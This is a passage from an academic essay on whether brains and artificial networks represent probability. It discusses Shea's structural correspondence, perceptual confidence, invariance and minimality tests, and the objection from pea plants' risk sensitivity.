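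Neural codes for uncertainty divide in the same way. A neuron that fires faster when the posterior has a larger variance is like the dance. Its rates across trials form an ordered series, so it is an analog representation by Maley's definition, but each trial has only one rate and nothing to compare it with. The three neurons for left, vertical and right could form a structural representation if a later circuit compared their rates on the same trial.

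A sceptic can reply that the system still relies only on correlations. When one place cell activates another, the two places are more likely to be close together, so the relation between the cells is itself a kind of detector. Shea accepts that such a correlation exists in very many cases but denies that the system always uses it. The philosopher Robert Cummins described a toy car steered by a pin that moves along a slot in a card, where the bends in the slot match the bends in a track. If the car starts with the pin in the right position and moves the pin forward as the wheels turn, it relies on the match between card and track. If a sensor constantly reset the pin to the car's true location, the card would match the track just as well, but the car would no longer use the match between distances on the card and on the track.

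Shea also argues that a structure can give content to a new part. A new place cell that had never responded to the rat's location could still represent a place because of its links to the other cells. A lone detector cannot gain content this way. The difference between detectors and structural representations therefore seems real. However, recordings of neurons that correlate with probabilities will rarely reveal it, because both would produce these correlations.

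### Which features of probability have to match?

Probabilities can be ranked and compared by ratio. The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add up, and they total 1 when those possibilities cover every case. A neural code can preserve some of these features and lose others. The table compares two sets of firing rates for the three tilts.

| | Probabilities | First code | Second code |
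|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Vertical | 0.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Right | 0.6 | 40 | 60 |
| Vertical ÷ left | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Right ÷ vertical | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Right's share of the total | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.6 |

Both codes preserve order, which is all an observer needs to name the most probable tilt. Only the second preserves ratios, which matter when the bets have different payoffs. Suppose a correct bet on right wins one point and a correct bet on vertical wins three. The bets are worth 0.6 and 0.9 points on average, so vertical is the better choice. A circuit that multiplied each rate by its payoff would get 60 and 90 from the second code and choose vertical. It would get 40 and 30 from the first code and choose right.

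The order of the single tilts' probabilities also doesn't determine how combinations compare. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 have the same order as 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, but only the second set makes "left or vertical" more probable than right. To match additivity, the neural response to a combination has to equal the sum of the responses to its parts. In the second code, a neuron for "left or vertical" should fire at 40. If it fired at 35, the code would not match additivity, even though the ratios among the single tilts were right.

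The rates in the second code add up to 100 instead of 1, but this is only a choice of unit as long as the total stays at 100. If the rates on the next trial are 40, 20 and 60, the neuron for right still fires at 60, but its share of the total has dropped from 0.6 to 0.5. An observer comparing bets on different tilts needs only the ratios between the rates and can ignore the total. The total matters when the observer can swap a one-point bet on right for a certain 0.55 points, because the bet is better on the first trial and the certain points are better on the second.

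A brain could deal with this by holding the total constant or by dividing by it later. Shea discusses a model of choice by the neuroscientist Rafal Bogacz that does the second. One pathway adds up the values for all available actions, another carries each value separately, and the model divides each value by the sum. It carries out an action once that action's probability passes a threshold.

Like the population code, the model uses a logarithmic scale, so differences between firing rates correspond to ratios between probabilities. If each doubling of probability added 10 spikes per second, for example, the three tilts might produce rates of about 17, 33 and 43. A researcher who checked the ratios of these rates could easily conclude, wrongly, that the code does not preserve the ratios of the probabilities. Researchers therefore need to know which relation later processing uses before they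 can tell what a code preserves.

Philosophers also ask how much numerical structure a state of confidence has. Elliott (2025), in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, argues that ratios between degrees of confidence are at least sometimes psychologically meaningful. On that view, being three times as confident in vertical as in left can be a fact about a person's mind and not just a result of the numbers chosen to describe it.

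Shea requires that the represented relation matter to the system's tasks, which suggests that different systems need to match different features of probability. A creature that only has to pick the most likely option needs states that match the order of the probabilities, but not their ratios. Order alone is weak evidence that a state represents probability in particular, because sizes, prices and preferences can also be ordered. Ratios are not conclusive either, since lengths and weights have them too. Additivity together with a fixed total is more distinctive, although the slices of a pie also have both.

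### Do experiences have the algebra that probability needs?

In the formal definition that Rahnev (2021) outlines, a probability function assigns numbers to the members of a σ-algebra, which is a collection of sets of possibilities. If the collection contains a set, it also contains the set of all the other possibilities, and if it contains several sets, it also contains their union. For the three tilts, the full collection has eight members: the empty set, three single tilts, three pairs, and all three tilts together. The posterior gives the pairs probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

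This structure cannot simply be assumed. In *The Probabilistic Argument for a Non-Classical Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, Suppes explains that we specify an algebra to make explicit which events can have probabilities, and that the usual algebra fails in quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a certain region, and its momentum can be in a certain range. Each is a well-defined event, but the algebra cannot always include the two together.

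Colombo and Fresco (2025), in *Why Perceptual Experiences cannot be Probabilistic*, raise a similar problem for perceptual confidence, the thesis that conscious perceptual experiences can be probabilistic. Their argument, published in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The thesis is committed to a notion of probability that certain formal conditions define.
2. Perceptual experiences do not satisfy those conditions.
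3. If they do not, then statements that ascribe perceptual confidence are undefined.
4. So the thesis cannot be true.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and the example of tilted gratings shows why someone might accept it. A faint grating can look roughly vertical, which is perhaps a way of looking like any of several neighbouring tilts. It is much harder to say what it would be for the grating to look "left or right but not vertical", or simply "not vertical". If nothing in experience corresponds to these combinations, experience lacks the structure that a probability function needs.

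A defender of perceptual confidence can reply that experience needs weights only for the single tilts, since the other weights follow by addition. But this requires a definite list of exclusive possibilities that covers every case, and it is unclear how an experience would come to include one. Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, argues that experience might have to assign a massive number of confidences, because people can divide what they see into categories in many ways. Ten exclusive categories produce 1,024 combinations. Denison concludes that confidence belongs to the outcomes of decisions. A decision does supply a list of possibilities. For example, someone who has to say whether a grating leans left or right has only two to weigh.

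A defender might instead reject the first premise and say that experiences only rank possibilities, or that they have probabilities in some weaker sense. Mathematicians have defined probability functions for logics in which a claim and its negation need not cover every case. This reply would make the third premise less of a problem, since a ranking can be well defined even where a probability is not. But the thesis would no longer be about probability in the ordinary sense, and its supporters would have to explain the weaker sense.

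The argument does not transfer directly to unconscious neural states. The ways a grating can look limit what an experience can be about, but nothing comparable limits the content of firing in the visual cortex. The formula for a population code defines a probability for every range of tilts and every combination of ranges. But Dobromir Rahnev has a general doubt about such formulas. He told a Vision Sciences Society symposium in 2022 that probability distributions are objects from set theory that do not easily apply to the brain. Researchers can always write down an algebra, but there may be nothing in the brain that corresponds to it.

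For a single feature, this doubt seems manageable. If a circuit added the activity for left to the activity for right to judge whether a grating was tilted at all, its processing would respect the combination "left or right". The doubt is more serious for perception as a whole, because nobody knows how to list everything a person might see.

### Matching the shape of a distribution

At the same symposium, Ömer Dağlar Tanrıkulu proposed two criteria for experiments on probabilistic vision. The probability distribution must come from the visual system itself, not merely from the experimenter's task, and the evidence must show that internal states correspond structurally to uncertainty about the stimulus, not just that they correlate with it. Tanrıkulu suggested that visual search experiments can meet both criteria.

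In these experiments, people look for an odd item among many distractors, such as one line whose tilt differs from the rest. Over repeated searches, they learn what the distractors are like and get better at ignoring them. The experimenter then gives the odd item a tilt that earlier distractors had. If people have learned to ignore that tilt, they take longer to find the item, so search times at many tilts show what they have learned. The method addresses the first criterion because the experimenter never asks people about the distribution of tilts.

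The second depends on the shape of the resulting curve. Suppose one group sees distractors spread evenly between −20 and 20 degrees, while another sees distractors from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation (about 11.5 degrees). People who had learned only the mean and standard deviation would search the same way in both groups. In the even distribution, a tilt of 10 degrees is as common as a tilt of 0, and a tilt of 25 never occurs. In the bell curve, a tilt of 10 is about 69 percent as common as a tilt of 0, and a tilt of 25 is about 10 percent as common. If people had learned the shape, search times should therefore stay level and then drop sharply in the first group, but fall gradually in the second.

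Chetverikov and Kristjánsson used a Bayesian model to recover distributions, which were more precise when people could combine information across features and locations. The distributions also had spatially organised asymmetries and biases. Chetverikov and Kristjánsson argue that a few summary statistics for the whole display could not explain this organisation, and that people tie the distributions to particular places and to other features.

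This is better evidence for a structural match than a correlation with difficulty would be, but the match is between search behaviour and the display, so inferring the internal state between them requires a model. Knowing how distractors vary also may not be the same as being uncertain about one of them. A distinction Chetverikov drew at the symposium helps explain why: representing that an object is more likely to have orange hues than green ones is different from representing that it is probably an orange and not an apple. Only the second is a posterior, because it concerns which stimulus produced an observation, while the first concerns which observations a stimulus produces.

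In *Can the Brain Build Probability Distributions?*, Lindskog, Nyström and Gredebäck (2021) looked for a similar match in brain activity using EEG, which records voltage through electrodes on the scalp. In their first experiment, 22 students listened passively to 620 tones over about 12 minutes. The pitches of 500 tones came from a bell curve centred on 600 or 700 hertz, with a standard deviation of 30 or 60 hertz. The other 120 tones were split equally into four groups, 200 and 400 hertz above and below the centre. For each tone, the researchers measured the voltage difference between two peaks, which came on average about 130 and 220 milliseconds after the tone began.

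They required the response to scale with how unlikely each tone was, to follow the shape of the distribution, and to change when the distribution changed. The response grew as tones got further from the centre, even among the four outlying groups, which were all equally common. When a later experiment used 500 tones with a two-peaked distribution, the response followed that shape rather than a bell curve.

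The evidence supports a match between neural responses and the order of the probabilities more than a match with their ratios. In the narrower bell curve, the nearer outlying tones are about 7 standard deviations from the centre and the further ones about 13. The curve is more than 10²⁸ times as high at the nearer tones as at the further ones. But the researchers fitted a response that grew by the same amount with each standard deviation from the centre.

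A simpler explanation is also possible. If neurons respond less to pitches close to those heard recently, their responses will take on the shape of any distribution of pitches, including one with two peaks. The responses would then resemble the distribution without representing a probability, unless later processes used them as probabilities.

### Learned reward probabilities and numbers

In *Neural structure mapping in human probabilistic reward learning*, Luyckx, Nili and colleagues (2019) compared brain activity for learned probabilities with brain activity for numbers. They recorded EEG from 46 people during two tasks. In one, people saw a rapid stream of ten digits from 1 to 6, some blue and some orange, and judged which colour had the higher average (22 people) or the lower average (24 people). In the other, they learned by trial and error how often each of six coloured donkey pictures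 gave a fixed reward. The reward probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, and the researchers never showed them or linked the pictures to numbers. People then chose between pairs of pictures.

The researchers measured how much the pattern of voltage across the scalp differed between items. Within each task, items close in rank produced similar patterns from about 100 milliseconds after they appeared. The main finding was that the patterns matched across tasks. From about 350 to 600 milliseconds, the pattern for the digit 6 was most like the pattern for the best-paying picture, the pattern for 1 was most like that for the worst-paying picture, and the items in between matched by rank in a similar way.

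Because the analysis matched the six digits to the pictures' ranks, it tested order much more than ratios. The patterns were also unevenly spaced. The best fit for the pictures raised each rank to a power of about 1.7, which makes the gap between the top two about two and a half times the gap between the bottom two. A second dimension in the data separated the best and worst items from the middle ones, and the researchers suggest it may reflect people's confidence in their choices.

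The journal's reviewers worried that the match might come from one overall signal that grew with both numbers and rewards, rather than from the patterns themselves. Luyckx and colleagues replied that a measure insensitive to the signal's overall size gave similar results, and that part of the match remained when they removed the largest dimension from the data. The reviewers also suspected that the highest value produced the match. The match became weaker without that value but did not disappear.

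Another worry was that the two tasks might put the brain into the same general state of evaluating magnitudes, without any shared code for particular magnitudes. The researchers answered that a signal for comparing two pictures should appear mainly when the second picture arrives, but the effect was equally strong for the first. Each digit's pattern was also closer to that of the picture with the same rank than to those of the other pictures. These findings make a mere comparison signal unlikely, but they don't show that the shared code represents probability, since a general sense of "more" and "less" would produce the same match.

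It is also unclear whether the brain uses the similarity between these patterns. Shea warns that neural patterns can be similar in an orderly way without any process using that similarity. Luyckx and colleagues suggest that a shared structure could help people learn new values faster, and they used simulations to show how this might work. They could not test this in their volunteers, who were adults and already knew numbers.

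Even a perfect match in this experiment would be with chances in the world, not with the observer's uncertainty. Suppose one picture has led to a reward on 8 of 10 trials and another on 800 of 1,000. The estimated chance is 0.8 for both, so a neural code for the chance of reward would be the same for both pictures. But the second estimate is about ten times as precise, so a code for the observer's uncertainty about the chance would have to differ between them.

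## Whether the state's function is to carry uncertainty alone

A neural code for contrast could resemble probabilities as closely as a code for certainty does, since contrast and certainty both range from less to more. The third proposed condition distinguishes the two codes by whether the state's function is to carry uncertainty about tilt or something else, such as contrast.

### Two meanings of "exclusive"

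Read strictly, the condition of exclusive function requires that the state contain no information about anything except uncertainty. A looser reading allows other information, as long as the state's only function is to carry uncertainty.

A device can have only one job and still carry other information. A fuel gauge's needle drops as the car uses petrol, so a passenger who knows when the driver last filled the tank can estimate how far the car has gone since then. But showing distance is not the gauge's job, because engineers designed it to show fuel and drivers use it to decide when to refill.

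Neither reading can apply to all the activity in a population code, because the pattern of spikes carries both the best estimate of the tilt and the uncertainty about it. A better candidate is the total number of spikes, which was 16 for the faint grating in the earlier example and 64 for the clear one. But if only contrast differs between trials, the total is as good a guide to contrast as to precision, so recordings cannot show whether its function is to carry contrast or precision.

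Changing the viewing time would help separate precision from contrast. Suppose the clear grating appears for a quarter as long and produces 16 spikes. By the formula for the code, the standard deviation is then 5 degrees, the same as for the faint grating, so the total spike count has followed precision and not contrast. Specks on the screen could raise the total while making the tilt harder to judge. If they added 16 spikes, spread evenly over neurons that prefer different tilts, the total for the faint grating would double.

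Later circuits might also use the total for something other than uncertainty. To find the best estimate, a circuit has to divide by the total, which gives 160 ÷ 16 = 10 degrees for the faint grating and 640 ÷ 64 = 10 degrees for the clear one. Here the total only cancels the effect of contrast on the estimate, so a circuit could do this division on every trial without treating any estimate as more certain than another.

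### Four criteria for neural representations

Walker and colleagues' paper lists four criteria that neuroscientists use when they claim that activity represents something. Walker and colleagues apply them to uncertainty as follows:

- **Sensitivity:** the activity changes when uncertainty changes.
- **Specificity:** the activity still changes with uncertainty when a rival quantity, such as contrast, stays fixed.
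- **Invariance:** the activity stays the same when the rival quantity changes but uncertainty does not.
- **Functionality:** the activity affects behaviour in the right way, for example by making the observer give less weight to an uncertain source.

Activity can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, turn the first three into formulas. They discuss features of the environment, but the formulas work equally well for uncertainty. If u is the observer's uncertainty, r the neural response and n a nuisance variable such as contrast, then:

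sensitivity = I(u; r) / H(u)

specificity = I(u; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | u) / H(r | u)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how much a quantity varies. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. The vertical bar means the quantity after it is already known. Specificity now means the share of the response's variation that uncertainty explains, which differs from its earlier meaning. The earlier check, which held contrast fixed, is now expressed as conditional sensitivity, I(u; r | n) / H(u | n).

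These measures can disagree. Suppose gratings are clear or faint and appear for a long or a short time, with all four combinations equally common. Observers are most certain about long, clear gratings, least certain about short, faint ones, and equally uncertain about the two combinations in between. Consider three neural states. The first depends on the level of uncertainty but also switches on and off at random. The second has a different pattern for each of the four combinations, so it fully encodes the condition. The third depends only on the grating's contrast.

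| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity with contrast fixed | Invariance to contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, plus random switching | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Full copy | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrast only | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Holding contrast fixed rules out the state that depends only on contrast, but the full copy passes that check perfectly. Only invariance separates the copy from the state that depends on uncertainty. Specificity ranks these two in the wrong order, because random switching makes a response vary for reasons unrelated to uncertainty without giving the response a second function.

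Pohl and colleagues offer no such formula for functionality. Whether the brain uses a state is a causal question, which statistical relations alone cannot answer. They also warn that the other measures depend on which rival quantities researchers include. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a neural response to redness will look like a response to ripeness, and researchers won't notice unless they include colour in the analysis.

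### Two ways of searching for uncertainty

Walker and colleagues divide research on the brain into two approaches, and each falls short in a different way of showing that a neural state's function is to carry uncertainty alone. In the correlational approach, scientists choose a proxy for the observer's uncertainty about a feature and look for neural activity that varies with it, without assuming anything about how neurons represent the feature. For example, Vilares and colleagues showed people clouds of dots and asked them to judge where the centre was. Activity in early visual cortex, measured with fMRI, was greater when the dots were more widely scattered. This activity might represent uncertainty about the centre, or it might just be a response to scattered dots.

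In code-driven research, scientists start with an assumption about how neurons represent the feature, use that assumption to calculate a posterior from each trial's activity, and treat the posterior's width as the observer's uncertainty. Geurts and colleagues did this for faint gratings and found that the width varied with how uncertain people said they were.

Code-driven studies rarely test invariance, and correlational studies test it more often. Code-driven studies that assume population codes do often test functionality. Code-driven studies also have one advantage in ruling out rival explanations, because they can check whether the decoded uncertainty predicts behaviour when the stimulus stays exactly the same. Even then, as Walker and colleagues point out, attention or some other internal process could explain the result.

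Code-driven studies usually find uncertainty in sensory areas, where the same neurons carry both the feature and the uncertainty about it, whereas correlational studies often find it in areas further from the senses, such as the prefrontal and parietal cortex. The code-driven approach in its current form would miss any part of the brain that carried only uncertainty, because it can detect uncertainty only in neurons that also represent the feature.

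### Rain, darkness and source invariance

Suppose a pedestrian sees a car approaching at night and decides not to trust their estimate of when it will arrive. According to Lippl and colleagues, the pedestrian may represent uncertainty about the car's speed, or may have learned to discount estimates of speed in the dark. A researcher could decode the right posterior in either case, because speed and darkness together contain enough information to compute it. Lippl and colleagues call this problem representational indeterminacy.

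Holding the scene's darkness or contrast constant does not completely solve the problem, because the brain's own estimate of contrast can still vary from trial to trial. Lippl and colleagues propose using several sources of uncertainty instead. Rain, like darkness, makes it harder for a pedestrian to judge a car's speed. A neural state might be the same on a dry, dark night as on a wet, brighter evening that leaves the pedestrian equally uncertain. If the same holds for other combinations of rain and darkness, the state has a property they call source invariance, and the simplest explanation is that it represents uncertainty.

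They add a second requirement, feature specificity, meaning that the state must carry uncertainty about a particular feature. A pedestrian may know how far away a car is but not how fast it is going, so later processes should be able to use these two uncertainties separately. This requirement excludes general effects of being unsure, such as increased alertness.

To test whether neurons in the primary visual cortex represent uncertainty about tilt, researchers would vary the contrast, darkness and spacing of the stripes to find combinations that leave the observer equally uncertain. The neurons should respond the same way to all of them, and a decoder should be unable to tell which source caused the uncertainty. The researchers would then make the colour or shape of the stimulus uncertain and check that the supposed signal for tilt uncertainty did not change.

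Real neurons are unlikely to be completely invariant, so Lippl and colleagues also suggest a test for partial invariance. Researchers could train a decoder to predict error rates from neural activity while contrast varies, then test it on stimuli that are hard to see because of darkness. The decoder should make similar predictions for equally uncertain stimuli if the neurons mainly carry uncertainty, and for stimuli with the same contrast if they mainly carry contrast. In their conference paper, Lippl and colleagues say that the more strongly a state encodes uncertainty compared with other information, the more it represents uncertainty. No particular number of sources of uncertainty is enough, although invariance is more convincing when the sources have little else in common.

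Source invariance would also be useful to the animal. A pedestrian with separate signals for rain and darkness would have to learn how to respond to each combination of the two in every new task, whereas a single signal for uncertainty would work across combinations and tasks.

The test depends on matching stimuli for uncertainty, but error rates measure uncertainty imperfectly. A pedestrian who underestimates how much rain impairs vision might make as many mistakes in rain as in darkness but feel more certain in the rain. A neural state that differed between the two conditions would fail the test, even though it accurately reflected the pedestrian's own uncertainty.

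It can also be hard to say whether a signal is specific to one feature. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael and colleagues in which people sorted items by shape on some trials and by colour on others. The same neural signal tracked uncertainty about whichever feature was relevant and ignored uncertainty about the other. The signal is therefore not a general effect of being unsure, but it is not tied to either shape or colour. It could represent uncertainty about the item's category, so whether it counts as specific depends on which feature researchers take it to concern.

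### Networks that seemed to learn probabilities

Researchers can examine artificial networks much more thoroughly than brains, in which no experiment can vary every possible source of uncertainty. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained simple networks on nine tasks, most of them standard in research on perception. Each network received signals from simulated sensory neurons whose firing varied randomly around an average rate. A number called the gain multiplied the average rates, much as contrast does, so a higher gain made the signals more reliable. After each trial, the network received only the correct answer, not a probability.

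The networks performed close to optimally and generalized to gains not used in training. In one demonstration, a network was trained to estimate a single quantity from two cues, using only 50 examples in which both cues were equally reliable. When Orhan and Ma varied the ratio of the two cues' gains over a 25-fold range, the network correctly gave more weight to the more reliable cue.

This performance did not show that the networks tracked the uncertainty of their final estimates. Orhan and Ma had trained them to minimise average squared error, which requires only the posterior mean. To look for information about the posterior's width, they took the hidden layer (the units between input and output) from a network trained on two cues, froze it, and placed it in a larger network with a third cue. They then trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three cues.

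The larger network needed the width of the first posterior. Suppose the first two cues together point to 13 degrees and the third points to 17. If the first two cues produce 64 spikes in total and the third also produces 64, the best estimate is 15 degrees. If the first two produce only 16 in total, the best estimate is 16.2. A hidden layer that passed on only "13 degrees" could not support both answers. The grafted networks were nearly optimal. Orhan and Ma concluded that the hidden layers had preserved information about uncertainty and that probabilistic inference emerges naturally in ordinary networks.

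They also found a possible code for this uncertainty. In several tasks, more reliable input activated fewer hidden units but made the active ones respond more strongly, so average activity stayed about the same. They established this by comparing the hidden units with the overall strength of the input, which depended on the gain. Because they changed reliability by changing the gain, the pattern of activity, like the spike count, might carry uncertainty or just gain.

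Orhan and Ma themselves remarked that information about uncertainty would probably survive in most such networks, because even random combinations of inputs tend to preserve information. This is a reason to doubt the graft as a test, since a hidden layer could pass it without computing a posterior, as long as it kept most of the information in its input.

### The functional information bottleneck

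Kalburge and Lengyel make this objection precise with a copycat network, whose hidden layer repeats its input. The copycat performs as well as the layer that Orhan and Ma trained when it is inserted into the three-cue network. It makes no error, but the rest of the network has to do all the inference.

Their alternative is the strictest version of exclusive function. A state must be sufficient, meaning it contains the posterior, and minimal, meaning it contains nothing else about the input. Formally, they minimize I(X; r), the information that the state r keeps about the input X, while holding I(z; X | r), the information it loses about the estimated quantity z, to at most a small tolerance α.

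Minimality is required because different inputs can lead to the same posterior. In the earlier example of sight and touch, 16 spikes centred on 10 degrees and 48 centred on 14 combined to give a mean of 13. If each sense produced 32 spikes, with vision centred on 12 degrees and touch on 14, the posterior would be the same. A minimal state is therefore identical in the two cases, while the copycat's state differs. Minimality also removes the need to list nuisance variables one by one, since a state that holds only the posterior is invariant to all of them.

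Kalburge and Lengyel call their method the functional information bottleneck. Mutual information is hard to estimate in networks, so they measure it indirectly by training probes on the hidden activity. They train one probe to recover the correct posterior and another to reconstruct the input. A state passes if the first probe succeeds and the second does poorly. To check whether the information is in an accessible format, they also train a simpler, linear probe to recover the posterior.

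They tested networks on three tasks from the 2017 study. In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons responded to the same quantity. In coordinate transformation, the groups responded to different quantities and the network had to estimate the sum, as when the brain adds the direction of the eyes to an object's position relative to the eyes. The networks for both tasks had a hidden layer of 200 units. The third task, Kalman filtering, was to follow a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements, giving each new measurement more weight when measurements were more reliable. For this task they used recurrent networks with 13 hidden units. Recurrent networks carry information from one step to the next.

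For comparison, they ran the same probes on copycats and on population codes they had built from the correct posteriors. The copycat for the third task held the last 13 measurements, which is enough to match a filter with unlimited memory almost exactly.

The networks trained on the first two tasks failed the test. Their hidden layers contained most of the information about the posterior, but the probe could reconstruct the input from them about as well as from a copycat. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations*, an abstract about these two tasks, describes the networks as close to re-representing their inputs. Networks trained on the two lowest gains were a partial exception. When they had to handle higher gains, they began to compress the input, especially in cue combination, but they also lost information about uncertainty. By the end of training, they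 resembled a system that computes the right mean but uses the same variance on every trial.

The recurrent networks also failed, which was more surprising. They discarded some information about older measurements, but much less than an ideal filter would. The probe also recovered the posterior much less accurately from them than from either comparison system. Both sufficiency and minimality got worse during training, even though the networks tracked the changing quantity accurately. Cutting the hidden layer to five units should have made copying the measurements a poor strategy, but it did not produce a better code for uncertainty. In cue combination, where four numbers are enough to specify the posterior, cutting the hidden layer from 200 units to as few as six made performance much worse and left less information about uncertainty.

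These results are good evidence that networks don't automatically form exclusive representations of posteriors when they learn to make good estimates. They are weaker evidence about systems that have to act on their uncertainty. The training rewarded only the best estimate, so the first two tasks did not require the networks to store the variance or discard the rest of the input.

Minimality may also be the wrong standard for the recurrent networks. Measurement noise stayed constant within a trial, but the networks were not given its level and had to infer it from earlier measurements. An ideal filter therefore has to retain information about the noise as well as the posterior for the current value, or it will weight the next measurement incorrectly. Orhan and Ma's recurrent networks had an easier task, because the strength of the input at each step indicated its reliability. The later networks'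 more serious failure was that they lacked much of the posterior, which would count against them even if minimality did not matter.

The copycat is also a less clear case of non-probabilistic coding than it seems. In cue combination, the input neurons already form population codes of the kind described earlier. If such codes represent distributions, a hidden layer that copies them represents one distribution for vision and another for touch, but has no single state for the two combined. A layer may therefore fail the minimality test because it has not combined the cues, even though it represents probabilities.

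### Neurons that carry several quantities

Many neurons respond to several features at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Pohl and colleagues discuss neurons in the primary visual cortex, which respond to contrast and the spacing of stripes as well as to tilt. Individual neurons' responses therefore vary with contrast, but a decoder can read tilt from the population regardless of contrast. Hardly any neuroscientist would conclude from this mixed selectivity that the visual cortex doesn't represent tilt.

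The same could be true of uncertainty. Suppose one neuron's firing rate is a signal for uncertainty plus a signal for contrast, and another's is the uncertainty signal minus the contrast signal. If uncertainty is 5 and contrast is 3, the neurons fire at 8 and 2. If contrast falls to 1 and a longer viewing time keeps uncertainty at 5, they fire at 6 and 4. Each neuron's rate depends on contrast as well as uncertainty, and both can be worked out from the two rates together. But the rates add up to 10 in both cases, so a later neuron that weighted them equally would receive input that depends only on uncertainty.

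Researchers take a lack of invariance seriously when it persists across a whole population of neurons. Pohl and colleagues describe a long dispute about whether parts of the parietal cortex represent the number of items a person sees or a mixture of number and size. Some studies found responses invariant to size and others did not. Pohl and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right if the neurons carry several related quantities and later processes can read number separately only when a task requires it. Similarly, a population might support a separate readout of uncertainty in some tasks and not in others, so failing to find one in a single task would not show that the population never supports it.

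Kalburge and Lengyel allow for such cases by distinguishing strong from weak probabilistic representation. (Rahnev and Block use "strong" and "weak" differently, to distinguish kinds of probabilistic perception.) A strong representation contains the posterior and irreversibly discards everything irrelevant to it. A weak one may keep other information, as long as a simple linear readout can extract only the posterior. They accept that the weak kind is often more sensible, because an animal cannot know which details it will need later. They also apply minimality only to local circuits, because the retina has to preserve much of its input and so the brain as a whole could never meet the requirement.

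This reply makes the theory much more plausible but weakens the test. In cue combination, a linear readout can recover the posterior from the copycat as well, so every system Kalburge and Lengyel tested counts as weakly probabilistic. The distinction is more informative in coordinate transformation, where a linear readout works less well for the copycat. The trained networks did better than the copycat there but worse than the population code, and the gap between what linear and flexible probes could recover was no smaller than in untrained networks. In Kalman filtering, Kalburge and Lengyel found little sign of even weak representation. An overly strict standard therefore doesn't fully explain the networks' failure.

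### A condition on representation or evidence for it

The strict reading of exclusive function is too demanding to be a condition on representation. It would exclude most accepted examples in the visual cortex, and it would rule out some cases of misrepresentation. Suppose a circuit's function is to carry uncertainty about tilt, but bright gratings make it signal slightly too much certainty. Someone who knew the true uncertainty could then learn something about brightness from the signal. On the strict reading, the circuit would therefore not represent uncertainty at all, although it is more natural to say that it misrepresents it.

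Meeting the strict reading is not enough either. Pohl and colleagues describe how activity can spill over into a brain area that plays no part in processing the feature. If an area received only the posterior this way, its activity would be both sufficient and minimal, but it would have no function because nothing would depend on it. Showing that a state meets the strict reading is also hard, because the claim rests on a probe's failure to reconstruct the input, and a better probe might succeed.

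The looser reading suits a theory of representation better, but "only job" is still too strong. One circuit might divide by the total number of spikes to remove the effect of contrast, while another uses the same total to set how much weight the estimate gets. The first use does not rule out the second. A more reasonable condition is that carrying uncertainty about the feature is one of the state's jobs, and that later processes can separate this uncertainty from whatever else the state carries.

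Source invariance and minimality are still useful evidence because they help rule out that a state carries only contrast, darkness or a copy of the input. But they concern what the state contains, and its function depends on how later processes use it. If a grating became brighter while added specks kept its tilt equally uncertain, a process that used the state as a measure of uncertainty should give the tilt estimate the same weight as before, whatever else had changed in the neurons.

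## How the system must use the state

A state could carry only uncertainty without affecting anything the system does. The fourth proposed condition, exploitation, therefore requires later processes to use the state in a way that helps explain the system's success. Ned Block's objection about pea plants is one reason to want this condition. In *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* (2018), he argues that a system can be sensitive to uncertainty without representing anything.

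### Pea plants in variable soil

Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, split each pea plant's roots between two pots. Both pots had the same average nutrient level, but it stayed constant in one and varied in the other. After three months, the researchers weighed the roots in each pot (The Scientist, *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*).

According to the University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'*, pea plants grew more roots in the pot with variable food levels when food was scarce (averaging below 0.01 grams per litre), and more in the pot with constant levels when it was plentiful (averaging 0.15 grams per litre or higher).

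Risk sensitivity theory, which biologists developed for animals, predicts this switch. A gamble makes sense when the safe option is certain to provide less than is needed. For example, a stranded traveller who needs 900 dollars to get home should prefer a coin toss for 1,000 dollars to a guaranteed 800, even though the toss is worth only 500 on average.

Pea plants have no nervous system, and Block points out that nobody has found anything in them that could be called a representation of uncertainty. Block concludes that the plants only behave as if they were monitoring uncertainty, and recommends taking the same view of the visual system until there is evidence that it represents uncertainty.

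Dener and colleagues suggest that some of the plants' behaviour may come from their non-linear response to nitrogen, without any mechanism that evolved to deal with variability. Suppose a root grows by 1, 2 and 5 units at nutrient levels of 1, 2 and 3, and by 9, 12 and 13 units at levels of 7, 8 and 9. In poor soil, a constant level of 2 produces 2 units of growth, while alternating between 1 and 3 averages 3 units. In rich soil, a constant level of 8 produces 12 units, while alternating between 7 and 9 averages 11. This imaginary plant would switch preferences as the real ones did, although nothing in it measures variability.

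The pea experiment measured only growth, whereas experiments on the visual system look for an inner state between the stimulus and the response. Gross grants that Block's objection applies to inner states too. Suppose a plant contained a chemical whose level followed the variability of the soil and controlled root growth. Many people would still hesitate to say that the chemical represented variability, so being sensitive to uncertainty and affecting behaviour may not be enough for an inner state to represent probabilities.

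### From correlation to representation

To explain what more is needed, Gross turns to a condition that Shea proposes in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. On this condition, a component of a system represents something if it carries exploitable correlational information about that thing and this information provides an unmediated explanation of how the system performs a task function. Unlike exploitable structural correspondence, the condition relies on correlations between single states and what they represent.

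A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that has been stabilised by evolution, learning, or its contribution to keeping the organism alive. If a monkey has learned to judge tilts for a juice reward, judging them correctly is one of its task functions.

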